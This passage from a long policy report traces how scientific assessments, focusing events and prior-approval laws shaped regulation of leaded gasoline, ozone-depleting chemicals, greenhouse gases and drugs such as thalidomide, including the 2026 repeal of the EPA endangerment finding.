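| 2007 | Greenhouse gases caused most of the recent warming | Above 90% |
| 2013 | People were the main cause of recent warming | Above 95% |
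| 2021 | People have warmed the planet | Stated as fact |

Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement rose from about 23 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025, an increase of two-thirds.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change wrongly stated in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and it tightened its procedures after an outside review. But its main findings held up, so a lack of credibility is a weak explanation for the rise in emissions. A better one is that the panel was becoming more certain that humans were warming the climate, which most governments had already accepted. They had signed a climate treaty in 1992, when the panel still thought the warming might be natural. The remaining dispute was over who would pay to replace the world's energy systems, and greater certainty about the cause of warming could not settle it.

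Emissions might have risen further without the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Their growth slowed from about 3% a year in the 2000s to under 1% a year in the decade to 2024, and governments used the IPCC's reports to justify targets and subsidies for renewable power. But cheaper solar panels and slower economic growth in China also explain part of the slowdown, and nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the IPCC.

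### The American endangerment finding

In the United States, the Clean Air Act turned scientific findings into a duty to act. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for pollution from new vehicles if the agency's head judges that the pollution endangers public health or welfare. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act. The EPA then had to judge whether these gases endanger public health or welfare, or give a reason consistent with the act for not doing so.

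In December 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made the endangerment finding, which formally determined that greenhouse gases from vehicles contribute to dangerous pollution. The agency relied heavily on assessments by the IPCC, the US National Research Council and the government's own climate research programme. Opponents sued, arguing that the EPA had handed its judgement to outsiders. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2012, reasoning that the agency did not have to prove again what the assessments had already established. Federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars and trucks followed the finding, and the EPA used similar findings to regulate power plants and oil and gas facilities.

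President Trump ordered a review of the EPA's 2009 endangerment finding on his first day back in office in January 2025. The EPA proposed to repeal it that August, initially drawing on a draft report by five scientists and economists sceptical of mainstream climate science. In September the National Academies of Sciences concluded in a new assessment that the finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had grown stronger since 2009. The EPA still repealed the finding on 12 February 2026, along with all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, as Jones Day's *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2026) explains.

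The EPA's final case for the repeal was mostly legal. It argued that the Clean Air Act gave it no authority to regulate vehicles in response to global climate change, and that doing so would be futile because it would barely affect temperatures. The states, cities and environmental groups that oppose the repeal argue that the EPA replaced the analysis behind the futility claim after public comment had closed. Menton (2026), a blogger who supports the repeal, quotes their motion in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*. *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026), by Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), examines the tension between the EPA's reading of the act and the 2007 ruling. But the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws, so either side could win.

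The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). Health and environmental groups had sued in February, and Massachusetts, California, New York and 19 other states followed in March. By mid-August the appeals court in Washington had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog critical of climate policy. In early November the repeal was still in force and the lawsuits were undecided. The 2009 finding has no legal effect for vehicles unless the courts restore it, although no scientific body of comparable standing has overturned the assessments behind it.

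### When assessments moved policy

Assessments changed policy quickly when they reached someone who already had a decision to make and was in a position to make it. British ministers in 1983 could turn to a fuel that other countries were already using, and the ozone negotiators had a treaty to write and an industry that was working on substitutes. The Federal Trade Commission also had a decision to make in 1964, but Congress took that decision away from it because the tobacco industry still had too much to lose.

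A fair process helped less than its designers might have hoped. The cigarette companies could veto members of Terry's committee and had no complaint about how he ran it, yet they disputed its conclusion for decades. The process may still have mattered to people with less at stake, such as doctors, journalists and smokers, who could see that the industry had helped choose the committee's members.

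An official assessment can also make a mistake harder to correct. The 1926 committee's conclusion about leaded gasoline stood for decades, partly because the government never funded a follow-up. The ozone treaty avoided this problem because it set a date for the next assessment.

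## Disasters and discoveries as triggers for action

Officials who have strong evidence of a harm may still do nothing until something forces a decision. In his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, the political scientist John Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem onto the government's agenda. Slow harms rarely produce such an event, and when they do, it can lead officials toward the wrong remedy.

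### Focusing events and policy windows

Kingdon described three "streams" that run through government mostly independently of each other. The problem stream consists of issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream of proposals specialists have already worked out, and the politics stream of elections, interest groups and the national mood. Major change becomes likely when all three come together in what he called a policy window.

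Kingdon built on a 1972 theory of organisations known as the "garbage can" model. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that the theory treats solutions as existing before anyone has a use for them, "looking for issues to which they might be an answer". This matters because attention moves on quickly, and most windows for action close before anyone uses them. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that a proposal may have to exist before the crisis, since officials seldom stay interested long enough to develop one from scratch.

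Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, refined Kingdon's loose definition of a focusing event. Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals a possible future harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. He called it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

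Attention does not guarantee a new law. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but American school shootings attract enormous attention and seldom change policy. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) suggests that on such divisive issues, each side uses the attention to promote its own account of the problem.

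### Why slow harms produce few such events

Lead from car exhaust fails most of Birkland's tests. It built up gradually, it reached people almost everywhere, and a few scientists worried about it decades before the public did. Problems like this usually reach the agenda through indicators, statistics such as death rates or average blood lead levels. Kingdon thought officials often needed an event to prompt them to act on indicators.

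Even the COVID-19 pandemic fits the definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues found that it spread over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to American health officials before most of the public had heard of it. It still took over Congress's agenda. But the 11 COVID laws Congress passed between March and August 2020 dealt with relief, testing and care, not with preventing the next pandemic. The study covered only the first months of the pandemic, when emergency relief was the obvious priority.

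A slow harm can come to public attention suddenly. Occasionally a discovery reveals the diffuse harm itself, as when scientists report that ozone has thinned over populated countries. More often, an accident reveals an acute version, in which a few people receive a large dose and quickly fall ill. Such an accident shows that a substance is dangerous in large amounts, but provides little evidence about exposure to small amounts over many years. Officials may then remove the cause of the accident without addressing the slow harm.

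### The deaths at Bayway

In late October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead, a gasoline additive, at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and become violent. Within about a week, five had died and 35 others had fallen ill.

Kovarik reports that seven workers had already died over the previous year at plants in Dayton, Ohio, and southern New Jersey, but nobody outside the companies had connected the deaths. They outnumbered the deaths at Bayway, but they happened one or two at a time and in different places. The Bayway workers died at about the same time and close to New York's newspapers, and their symptoms were strange enough to make front pages around the world.

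On 30 October Thomas Midgley of General Motors poured the additive over his hands in front of reporters and blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. He had taken time off the previous year to recover from lead poisoning. Midgley and the companies also argued that the diluted additive was safe for drivers. Gasoline contained less than one part additive per thousand, so someone could consistently believe that the fuel was harmless even though the factory was deadly.

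The Bureau of Mines report on animals came out the next day, and *The New York Times* put "No peril to public" in its headline. In an editorial that November, the paper compared the additive to explosives and aeroplanes, which people kept making despite the dangers. The paper was assuming that the additive endangered only factory workers. Yandell Henderson, the leading critic, had told reporters that exhaust could poison people on Fifth Avenue, but even he at first described an acute danger, a sudden attack of gas poisoning and mania from a faulty car.

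The deaths led New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey to ban leaded gasoline, and led Ethyl to suspend sales everywhere shortly before the Washington conference of May 1925. The accident put street exposure on the agenda, but only until the 1926 committee cleared the fuel and Ethyl resumed sales. The critics also lacked a ready proposal, because they had suggested other additives without agreeing on one.

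Better factory equipment made deaths like those at Bayway much rarer, so there were fewer of the accidents most likely to bring reporters back. People eventually forgot the episode. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, *The New York Times* called the ordinance the first of its kind, although it had covered the bans of the 1920s.

### Sulfanilamide and the London smog

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, without testing whether the mixture was safe, and American law did not require a test. More than 100 people died within weeks, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration could seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

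Congress had been arguing since 1933 about a bill to replace the 1906 food and drug law. After the deaths, legislators added a requirement that companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed the law in June 1938. All three of Kingdon's streams were present: a problem everyone could understand, a bill already in Congress, and voters who had read about dead children. The cause was easy to identify because the victims had all taken the same medicine shortly before they died.

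London's smog of December 1952 was a harder case, because Londoners had breathed coal smoke for centuries. For five days, cold, still air trapped the smoke near the ground. Officials first attributed about 4,000 deaths to the smog, and a later estimate that included deaths in the following months was about 12,000. Many of the dead already had heart or lung disease, and nobody knew how many had died until clerks counted the death certificates.

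Ministers at first saw no need for new laws. In 1953 they appointed a committee under the engineer Hugh Beaver, partly to appear active, and it recommended strict controls on smoke. A Conservative backbencher, Gerald Nabarro, then introduced his own bill, which he withdrew when the government promised one. The Clean Air Act of 1956 let local councils ban smoke from homes as well as factories and helped households pay for new fireplaces.

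The smog alone does not explain the law, since a fog in 1880 had killed more than 1,000 Londoners without leading to a similar law. The later smog made an existing proposal urgent. By the 1950s, Manchester and Coventry had already tried smokeless zones, and more households could switch to coke, gas or electricity.

An acute event is most useful when the remedy for it also reduces an underlying slow harm. Both the London smog and Bayway were acute versions of such a harm. In London, the smoke that killed people in five days came from the same chimneys as the smoke that damaged lungs every winter, so any law that prevented another deadly smog would also reduce everyday exposure. At Bayway, the workers had inhaled concentrated vapour inside a factory, so a manufacturer could protect them without taking any lead out of gasoline.

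### Did the ozone hole cause the Montreal Protocol?

The ozone hole looks like a perfect focusing event. In the usual account, which Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* repeats, efforts to regulate chlorofluorocarbons made little progress until scientists found the hole in 1985, and governments signed a treaty two years later. The dates complicate this account:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments set a 1987 target for a binding agreement |
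| May 1985 | Farman's team publishes the Antarctic measurements |
| December 1986 | Formal negotiations begin |
| June 1987 | President Reagan approves the American position |
| September 1987 | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel confirms ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere |

The 1987 target came from a resolution that the United States and its allies introduced at the end of a conference in Vienna. European industry opposed the resolution, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019), an essay that draws on a book of the same name by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Governments set the target two months before the discovery of the ozone hole was published, so its publication cannot explain their decision.

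The negotiators did not base their case on the hole either. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that most scientists at the time of the negotiations considered the hole an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. Albritton, an American government scientist, also said in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk given soon after the treaty, that nobody had offered the hole as a rationale, because scientists had not agreed on its cause.

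The scientists gave the negotiators forecasts instead. If emissions grew by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. Freezing emissions would hold the average loss to about 2%, but the loss would still reach 7% at 60° north, roughly the latitude of Oslo and Helsinki. Albritton thought this difference between latitudes was perhaps the most persuasive point, because it showed that a freeze might not be enough. Measurements of ozone outside Antarctica were less helpful. One satellite instrument showed a large decline at high altitudes, but its sensors drifted, and scientists disagreed about whether to trust its readings.

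Forecasts also helped settle the argument inside the American government. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and several agencies opposed deep cuts. In May 1987, Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths, with benefits around 100 times the costs. A further 30% cut would prevent another 79,000. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), the council had at first been sceptical, so its conclusion carried weight with undecided officials. The State Department also warned that, without a treaty, courts would probably force the United States to cut alone. Reagan sided with the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency on every disputed point.

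The hole may still have mattered politically. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one", because a hole attracted journalists in a way a declining trend could not. Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, likewise argues that public concern, created partly by campaigners and outspoken scientists, contributed more to the controls than official assessments did. But polls give this view limited support. Dialogue Earth concludes from incomplete survey data that people in the late 1980s were no more worried about ozone than people later were about climate change.

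American policy became much more ambitious after the discovery. Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who wrote a newspaper column at the time, noted that in November 1986 the United States stopped asking for a ban on aerosols alone and proposed a 95% cut in production. But production of the chemicals had also started rising again, and the large international assessment had come out earlier that year. The rise in production led DuPont's scientists to review the evidence in 1986, and the company came to support a limit because of their models, which did not predict the hole. The hole probably made it easier to win support for a strong treaty, but governments would likely have signed some treaty without the discovery.

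The findings of March 1988 had a clearer effect. The panel reported ozone losses of 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. These losses were small, but they had already happened, and the hole now had a confirmed cause. To Benedick, the most alarming implication was that the models behind the treaty had predicted neither result and so were probably underestimating future losses. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported that the head of the Environmental Protection Agency called for a complete phase-out that September, more than three months before the treaty's 50% cut came into force.

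The losses had built up over 17 years, and nobody fell ill on the day the panel reported. The panel turned this slow trend into news by checking decades of measurements and announcing the result all at once. This supports DeLeo and colleagues' view that no sharp line separates indicators from focusing events.

### The hot summer of 1988

Three months after the ozone panel reported, the United States was in a severe drought. On 23 June, with the temperature in Washington close to 37°C, the NASA climate scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee he was 99% confident that the planet's warming was a real trend and not natural variation. Newspapers put the testimony on their front pages. Hansen was more definite than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change was two years later.

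A conference in Toronto the following week called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, and members of Congress introduced about 30 climate bills that year. None of them produced a binding limit on emissions. Industrialised countries first agreed to binding international targets in Kyoto in 1997, and the US Senate had already made clear that it would not accept them. Grundmann notes that the targets were about 5% below 1990 emissions, while climate scientists had estimated that stabilising the climate would take a cut of more than 60%.

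Hansen's testimony drew attention to the problem, but the other two streams were missing. Nobody had a replacement for coal and oil comparable to the substitutes DuPont was developing for its chemicals, and a law that raised energy prices would have affected nearly every voter.

The drought was also an uncertain sign of global warming. Hansen himself said that nobody could blame a particular heatwave on greenhouse gases, but that such heatwaves would become more likely. Later in 1988, Kevin Trenberth and two colleagues attributed the drought mainly to unusual temperatures in the Pacific Ocean. Hansen and Trenberth's team could both be right, since Hansen was describing a long-term trend and Trenberth's team was explaining a single summer. But people who had become worried because of the weather had less reason to stay worried when it changed.

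## Thalidomide and the approval of drugs before sale

Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for about four years before its maker withdrew it, and governments rewrote their drug laws soon afterwards. The new laws required prior approval, which meant that nobody could sell a product until a public body had reviewed evidence about it. The United States already had a weak form of this rule, which Congress passed after the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937.

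### From launch to withdrawal

Chemie Grünenthal, a West German company, launched thalidomide in late 1957 as a sedative called Contergan and advertised it as completely harmless. Mice had survived oral doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram, while 300 milligrams per kilogram of an older sedative, phenobarbitone, killed half the mice given it. But according to the book chapter *The History of Thalidomide*, the company's researchers never measured how much thalidomide reached the animals' blood. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the British distributor, Distillers, suspected that the mice had absorbed very little of it. He later found that a finely ground version in sugar solution, which Grünenthal was selling for children, was highly toxic to mice. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale, although researchers had already given a rival sedative, meprobamate,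 to breeding rats to check its effects on their young.

The first warnings about Contergan concerned nerve damage. In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss told Grünenthal about three patients who had developed it after taking the drug for a year. The company replied that it knew of no such effects, though doctors and pharmacists had been reporting them since April. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal moved to make the drug available only on prescription.

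By then, German doctors were also seeing babies whose hands or feet grew almost directly from the trunk, a defect called phocomelia. One clinic had seen four cases of limb deformity between 1950 and 1959, then 13 in ten months. In Sydney, the obstetrician William McBride delivered three babies with similar defects between 4 May and 8 June 1961. Thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had taken, and McBride persuaded his hospital to stop using it on 13 June. He also told Distillers' Australian representatives, but the company's British office did not receive the news until 21 November.

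Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, reached the same conclusion independently. He first suspected thalidomide on 11 November and telephoned a warning to Grünenthal on 16 November. According to a book from Sydney University Press, he had found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken the drug early in pregnancy. Grünenthal stopped selling it on 27 November, after ten days of argument. In a lecture that Whonamedit's *Widukind Lenz* reproduces, Lenz attributed the withdrawal largely to newspaper reports and said that sales continued for months in Belgium, Brazil, Canada, Italy and Japan.

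Thalidomide injured about 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, and many more died before birth, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, puts the number of damaged embryos worldwide at about 15,000. Many of the children died young, and nobody kept a full count.

### Why doctors noticed within a few years

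Phocomelia was so rare that a few cases were enough to alarm a doctor. If it normally occurred once in 25,000 births, McBride's hospital, with 4,000 births a year, would expect one case about every six years. The chance of three in any given five weeks would be less than one in a million. If thalidomide had caused only heart defects, which affect about 1% of babies, the hospital would have expected about four cases in five weeks without the drug. Three more would have looked like bad luck, since chance alone would produce seven or more cases in about one in ten five-week periods.

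The injury also appeared within nine months of exposure, while mothers could still remember what they had taken and doctors still had the records. Diethylstilboestrol, a hormone that doctors prescribed to pregnant women, also caused a rare injury, a vaginal cancer, but it appeared in their daughters about two decades later. James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* credits one patient's mother with suggesting the link.

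Even with these advantages, doctors nearly missed the cause. In August 1961 a German paediatrician, Weicker, found that five of 20 mothers mentioned Contergan. He dropped the idea that the drug was the cause because he wrongly believed that Americans were using it widely and having no such babies. This was the opposite of Kehoe's mistake, which was to treat people exposed to lead as an unexposed control group.

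Some experts still doubted the link between thalidomide and malformations in April 1962, because some women had taken the drug and had healthy babies, while others had affected babies and said they had never taken it. Researchers then established that the drug caused damage only when taken during a few weeks of early pregnancy, and that some combination medicines contained it without naming it. The most convincing evidence was that the epidemic ended after the drug was withdrawn. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, had also found that other malformations did not increase in Hamburg over the same period.

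### Kelsey and the 60-day clock

Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist, joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in August 1960. A month later she received an application from the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill, under the name Kevadon. Her supervisors thought it would be an easy case for a newcomer.

The 1938 law gave the FDA 60 days to object to a company's evidence that a drug was safe. If the agency did not object, the company could start selling the drug. Reviewers who found gaps in the evidence could declare the application incomplete, and the company then had to resubmit it and wait for another review. Kelsey and her colleagues repeatedly declared the thalidomide application incomplete, which held the drug back without a final rejection.

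Kelsey described the reviewers' findings in an oral history for the FDA. The chemist, Lee Geismar, could read German and spotted mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, asked whether poor absorption made the drug look safer than it was. Kelsey reviewed the human studies and thought most of the roughly 30 doctors' reports were more like testimonials than science. Her husband, a government pharmacologist, called one section "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon", according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

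In early 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a Scottish doctor, Leslie Florence, about four patients with nerve damage. She asked Merrell for more evidence of safety and told it to question the American doctors who had tested the drug. Joseph Murray, who handled the application for Merrell, had seen the letter but had not mentioned it to her. He went to Europe and came back suggesting that the patients might have had poor diets. In May Kelsey wrote to him that Merrell had apparently known about the nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly. Murray considered her letter slightly libellous.

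The nerve damage led her to ask about pregnancy. She reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could injure an adult, a fetus exposed for up to nine months might also be at risk. FDA doctors already knew that some hormone treatments had masculinised baby girls. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy and was unwilling to do more studies, but it offered to print a warning on the label.

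Merrell had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses, according to the historian Cheryl Warsh (2018), and wanted to start selling it before Christmas, the best season for sedatives. Murray telephoned Kelsey repeatedly. In September 1961 Merrell brought its own investigators to a meeting, where some of them accused the FDA of obstruction. Kelsey recalled that the criticism ended when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy and nobody had the data. In a memo of 26 September, quoted in KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019), she recorded that Murray had asked for a release date and that she had again raised the drug's possible effect on a fetus.

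Murray called on 30 November with the news from Germany. Kelsey admitted she was very surprised, because her objections had been theoretical. She had insisted on evidence for 14 months, and during that time the harm to European families showed that thalidomide caused birth defects. Kelsey had not discovered this herself. If Merrell had been the first company in the world to sell thalidomide, her questions might well have led to approval with a warning on the label.

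The delay still prevented a disaster. Lenz and Knapp found that 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg were affected. At that rate the United States, with more than four million births a year, would have had about 7,000 affected babies annually. Hamburg was probably worse than average, but even a tenth of its rate would have meant hundreds of children a year.

### The Americans who took it anyway

According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, Merrell had already distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. This was mostly legal, because companies could send unapproved drugs to qualified investigators if the drugs were labeled for investigational use. Merrell's salesmen told doctors that approval was close and that they didn't need to worry much about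 keeping records.

The FDA thought only about 40 doctors had the drug. It asked for the complete list on 11 April 1962, days after the heart specialist Helen Taussig had shown Kelsey photographs of injured German children. In December, Merrell had sent its first warning to only a limited number of investigators. FDA inspectors then had to visit more than 1,000 doctors to collect the remaining tablets.

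The agency eventually identified 17 affected children in the United States. Kelsey attributed ten of these cases to Merrell's samples and the rest to tablets from abroad. The true number was probably somewhat higher, because many doctors had kept no records and some patients never knew what they had taken.

### How a bill about prices became a safety law

Senator Estes Kefauver had spent years investigating the drug industry, mainly because he thought its prices were too high. His bill would have changed patent law to increase competition, and it strengthened the FDA's control over drug testing. It had little support and was losing momentum in July 1962, when Kefauver alerted the press to thalidomide. *The Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page. Time (1962) reported that both houses of Congress then passed a revised bill unanimously. President Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

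Most of the price provisions in Kefauver's bill had been dropped. According to the introduction to another FDA oral history, Congress would probably have passed no law without thalidomide. In Kingdon's terms, a policy window had opened for a different problem from the one Kefauver mainly wanted to solve, so only part of his bill became law.

The law was also an imperfect response to the disaster. Its best-known requirement, proof that a drug works, would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The new rules on trials dealt more directly with what had gone wrong in the United States. The table compares the old law with the *Drug Amendments of 1962* (U.S. Congress, 1962) and the regulations that followed.

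| Question | 1938 law | 1962 law |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if the FDA does nothing? | Sales can begin after 60 days | Sales remain illegal |
| What must the maker show? | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| What must it do before testing a drug on people? | Label the drug as investigational | Give the FDA evidence that justifies the trial |
| Must patients in trials consent? | No | Yes, with exceptions |
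| Must the maker report problems after approval? | No general duty | Yes |

The 1938 law already required makers to prove their drugs safe, but a drug could go on sale without that proof if an overworked or forgetful reviewer missed the deadline. After 1962 the FDA had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, and the drug could no longer be sold just because the FDA missed the deadline. The maker also kept the burden of proof after approval. The FDA could withdraw a drug if new evidence meant that it was no longer shown to be safe, without having to prove it dangerous. When Kehoe defended leaded gasoline in 1925, he had argued that a product's critics should have to prove it dangerous.

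To show effectiveness, companies needed "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, which ruled out testimonials like those Merrell had submitted. The consent rule was weaker, because doctors could skip consent when they judged it not feasible or against the patient's interests. Senator Jacob Javits had added the rule late in the debate, after learning that many thalidomide patients had not known the drug was experimental.

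### The drug lag

American companies introduced about 50 new drugs a year in the late 1950s and only 17 a year in the late 1960s, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 law. He used trends from before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and sales figures to estimate what the missing drugs would have been worth to patients. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine report, he found that the law halved the number of new drugs, doubled the cost of developing one, and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

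Other economists challenged the study, including McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975). Research also became less productive in Britain, which had no comparable law in the 1960s, so the American law can explain only part of the decline. And sales are a poor measure of a drug's value if doctors cannot tell which drugs work. Peltzman concluded that the law had not reduced the share of ineffective drugs. But the FDA reviewed products that had come onto the market before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

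Another critic, the pharmacologist William Wardell, compared Britain and the United States and found that many drugs reached British patients years earlier, a gap that became known as the drug lag. One of his main examples was practolol, a heart drug he thought could save thousands of American lives a year. British doctors then found that it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. However, similar drugs without this defect did reduce deaths after heart attacks, so the wait for those drugs harmed American patients.

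The drug lag is itself a diffuse harm. A patient who dies because a useful drug is still under review looks like any other patient who dies of the disease, and the family has no reason to blame the FDA. A child injured by an approved drug can appear before Congress. Regulators therefore have more to fear from a bad approval than from a long delay, which makes the critics' argument plausible even if Peltzman's total is too high.

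Patients with AIDS were an exception because they knew which drugs they were waiting for and organised. In 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a proxy measure, such as a count of immune cells, as long as it completes further trials afterwards. Congress also began charging companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and reviews became much shorter. In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine three weeks after the application, following a trial with more than 40,000 participants.

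Faster routes to approval have drawbacks too. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Thalidomide returned in 1998 as a treatment for a painful complication of leprosy, and the FDA restricted its distribution. The Slone Epidemiology Center's *Evaluation of the Thalidomide Fetal Exposure Prevention Program (Thalidomide Survey)* describes how researchers surveyed patients to check whether the precautions were working.

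### What a test before sale can catch

Testing drugs before sale is best at finding harms that are quick and common. Even a small animal study would have revealed the poison in the 1937 sulfanilamide medicine.

Thalidomide's danger would have been harder to detect in animal tests. A 2026 critique, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise*, calls the 1962 law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and argues that such tests would have missed the danger because thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice. *The History of Thalidomide* contradicts this, reporting that Somers produced limb defects in rabbits within five months of the drug's withdrawal and that others later found defects in rats, though rat fetuses more often died. Some early experiments did miss the effect, partly because rats eat deformed pups and partly because thalidomide breaks down quickly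 in solution. Competent tests in several species would probably have revealed the danger, though a routine test in one species might have missed it.

Rare injuries usually don't show up in human trials. If a drug seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including at least one victim. If ten million people later take the drug, it will harm about 1,000 of them.

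A small increase in a common disease is even harder to detect. Suppose a drug raises the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.2%. A one-year trial would need about 43,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among ten million users, the drug would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks a year, and no doctor would see anything unusual. Regulators therefore also need reports and comparisons after a drug goes on sale. Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme after thalidomide so that doctors could report suspected side effects. Such schemes work well for an injury as strange as phocomelia, but a doctor is unlikely to report an ordinary heart attack.

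Trials also end too early to find harms that take years to appear. A study of pregnant women taking diethylstilboestrol would have missed their daughters' cancers if it had ended when the women gave birth. Other harms depend on how many people use a product, or how they use it. The trials of the opioid painkiller OxyContin could not show what would happen when doctors prescribed it to millions of people. Chlorofluorocarbons would have passed almost any safety test of the 1930s, since they were neither flammable nor poisonous in ordinary use. They became dangerous only because people around the world released so much of them.

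Leaded gasoline passed something like a pre-sale test when the 1926 committee cleared it, so prior approval alone might not have kept it off the market. The 1962 law's rules for products already on sale would have helped more, because they would have required Ethyl to keep reporting what it learned and let the government withdraw approval once new evidence cast doubt on the fuel's safety.

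## Substitutes, entrenchment and the cost of correction

A government can withdraw a product much more cheaply in its first year than in its fortieth, because few people have yet built machines for it or come to earn a living from it. Entrenchment, the build-up of equipment, jobs, habits and political interests around a harmful practice, grows with sales and makes the practice harder to abandon. The cost of stopping usually falls once a good substitute matures.

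David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While people can still change a technology easily, they do not know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, changing it has become slow and expensive. Leaded gasoline fits the second half better than the first, because critics predicted the harm in 1925, when abandoning it would still have been easy.

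### The alternatives to lead in the 1920s

Ethyl suspended sales in May 1925, little more than two years after leaded gasoline reached the market. American drivers could do without it for about a year because the low-compression engines of the time ran on ordinary gasoline.

Manufacturers who wanted more powerful engines needed something to stop the knocking. In October 1921 Thomas Midgley drove a high-compression car fueled by gasoline containing 30% alcohol from Dayton to a meeting of engineers in Indianapolis, where he praised the fuel. But he estimated that alcohol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, several times the price of gasoline. Benzene from coal could supply only about 20% of the fuel the country needed.

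Alcohol was more practical than that price suggests. Needleman and Gee include Kovarik's account of a US Department of Commerce report that was printed days before the Washington conference but not released. The report found that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alternatives to lead, mostly alcohol blends. Their experience shows that cars could run without lead at a price drivers would pay, but it does not prove that alcohol would have been cheap in the United States, because many of those countries had little oil of their own.

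Ethyl then made the alternatives harder to sell. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American gasoline contained Ethyl's additive, and the company barred dealers from wholesaling the additive if they cut prices or used alcohol in other fuels. About 2,000 filling stations in the Midwest sold Agrol, a blend made with alcohol from crops, at the same price as leaded gasoline. Agrol cost dealers a penny more to handle, and its plant closed in 1939. In 1940 the Supreme Court ordered Ethyl to supply all qualified customers, but this came too late to help Agrol.

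### General Motors changes sides

By 1970 car makers had spent decades designing engines around leaded fuel. Most cars needed gasoline rated at 94 or 100 octane, a measure of resistance to knocking, and removing the lead would have lowered the rating by about six points. Business Week's *Who foots the tab for lead-free gas?* (1970) reports an estimate by the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade group, that converting the refineries would cost $4.2 billion and add slightly more than 2 cents a gallon to operating costs. John Logan, who ran a refining technology company, called such figures self-serving and thought the extra cost could be under 1 cent. Logan also had a financial interest, because he hoped to sell refining equipment and catalytic converters.

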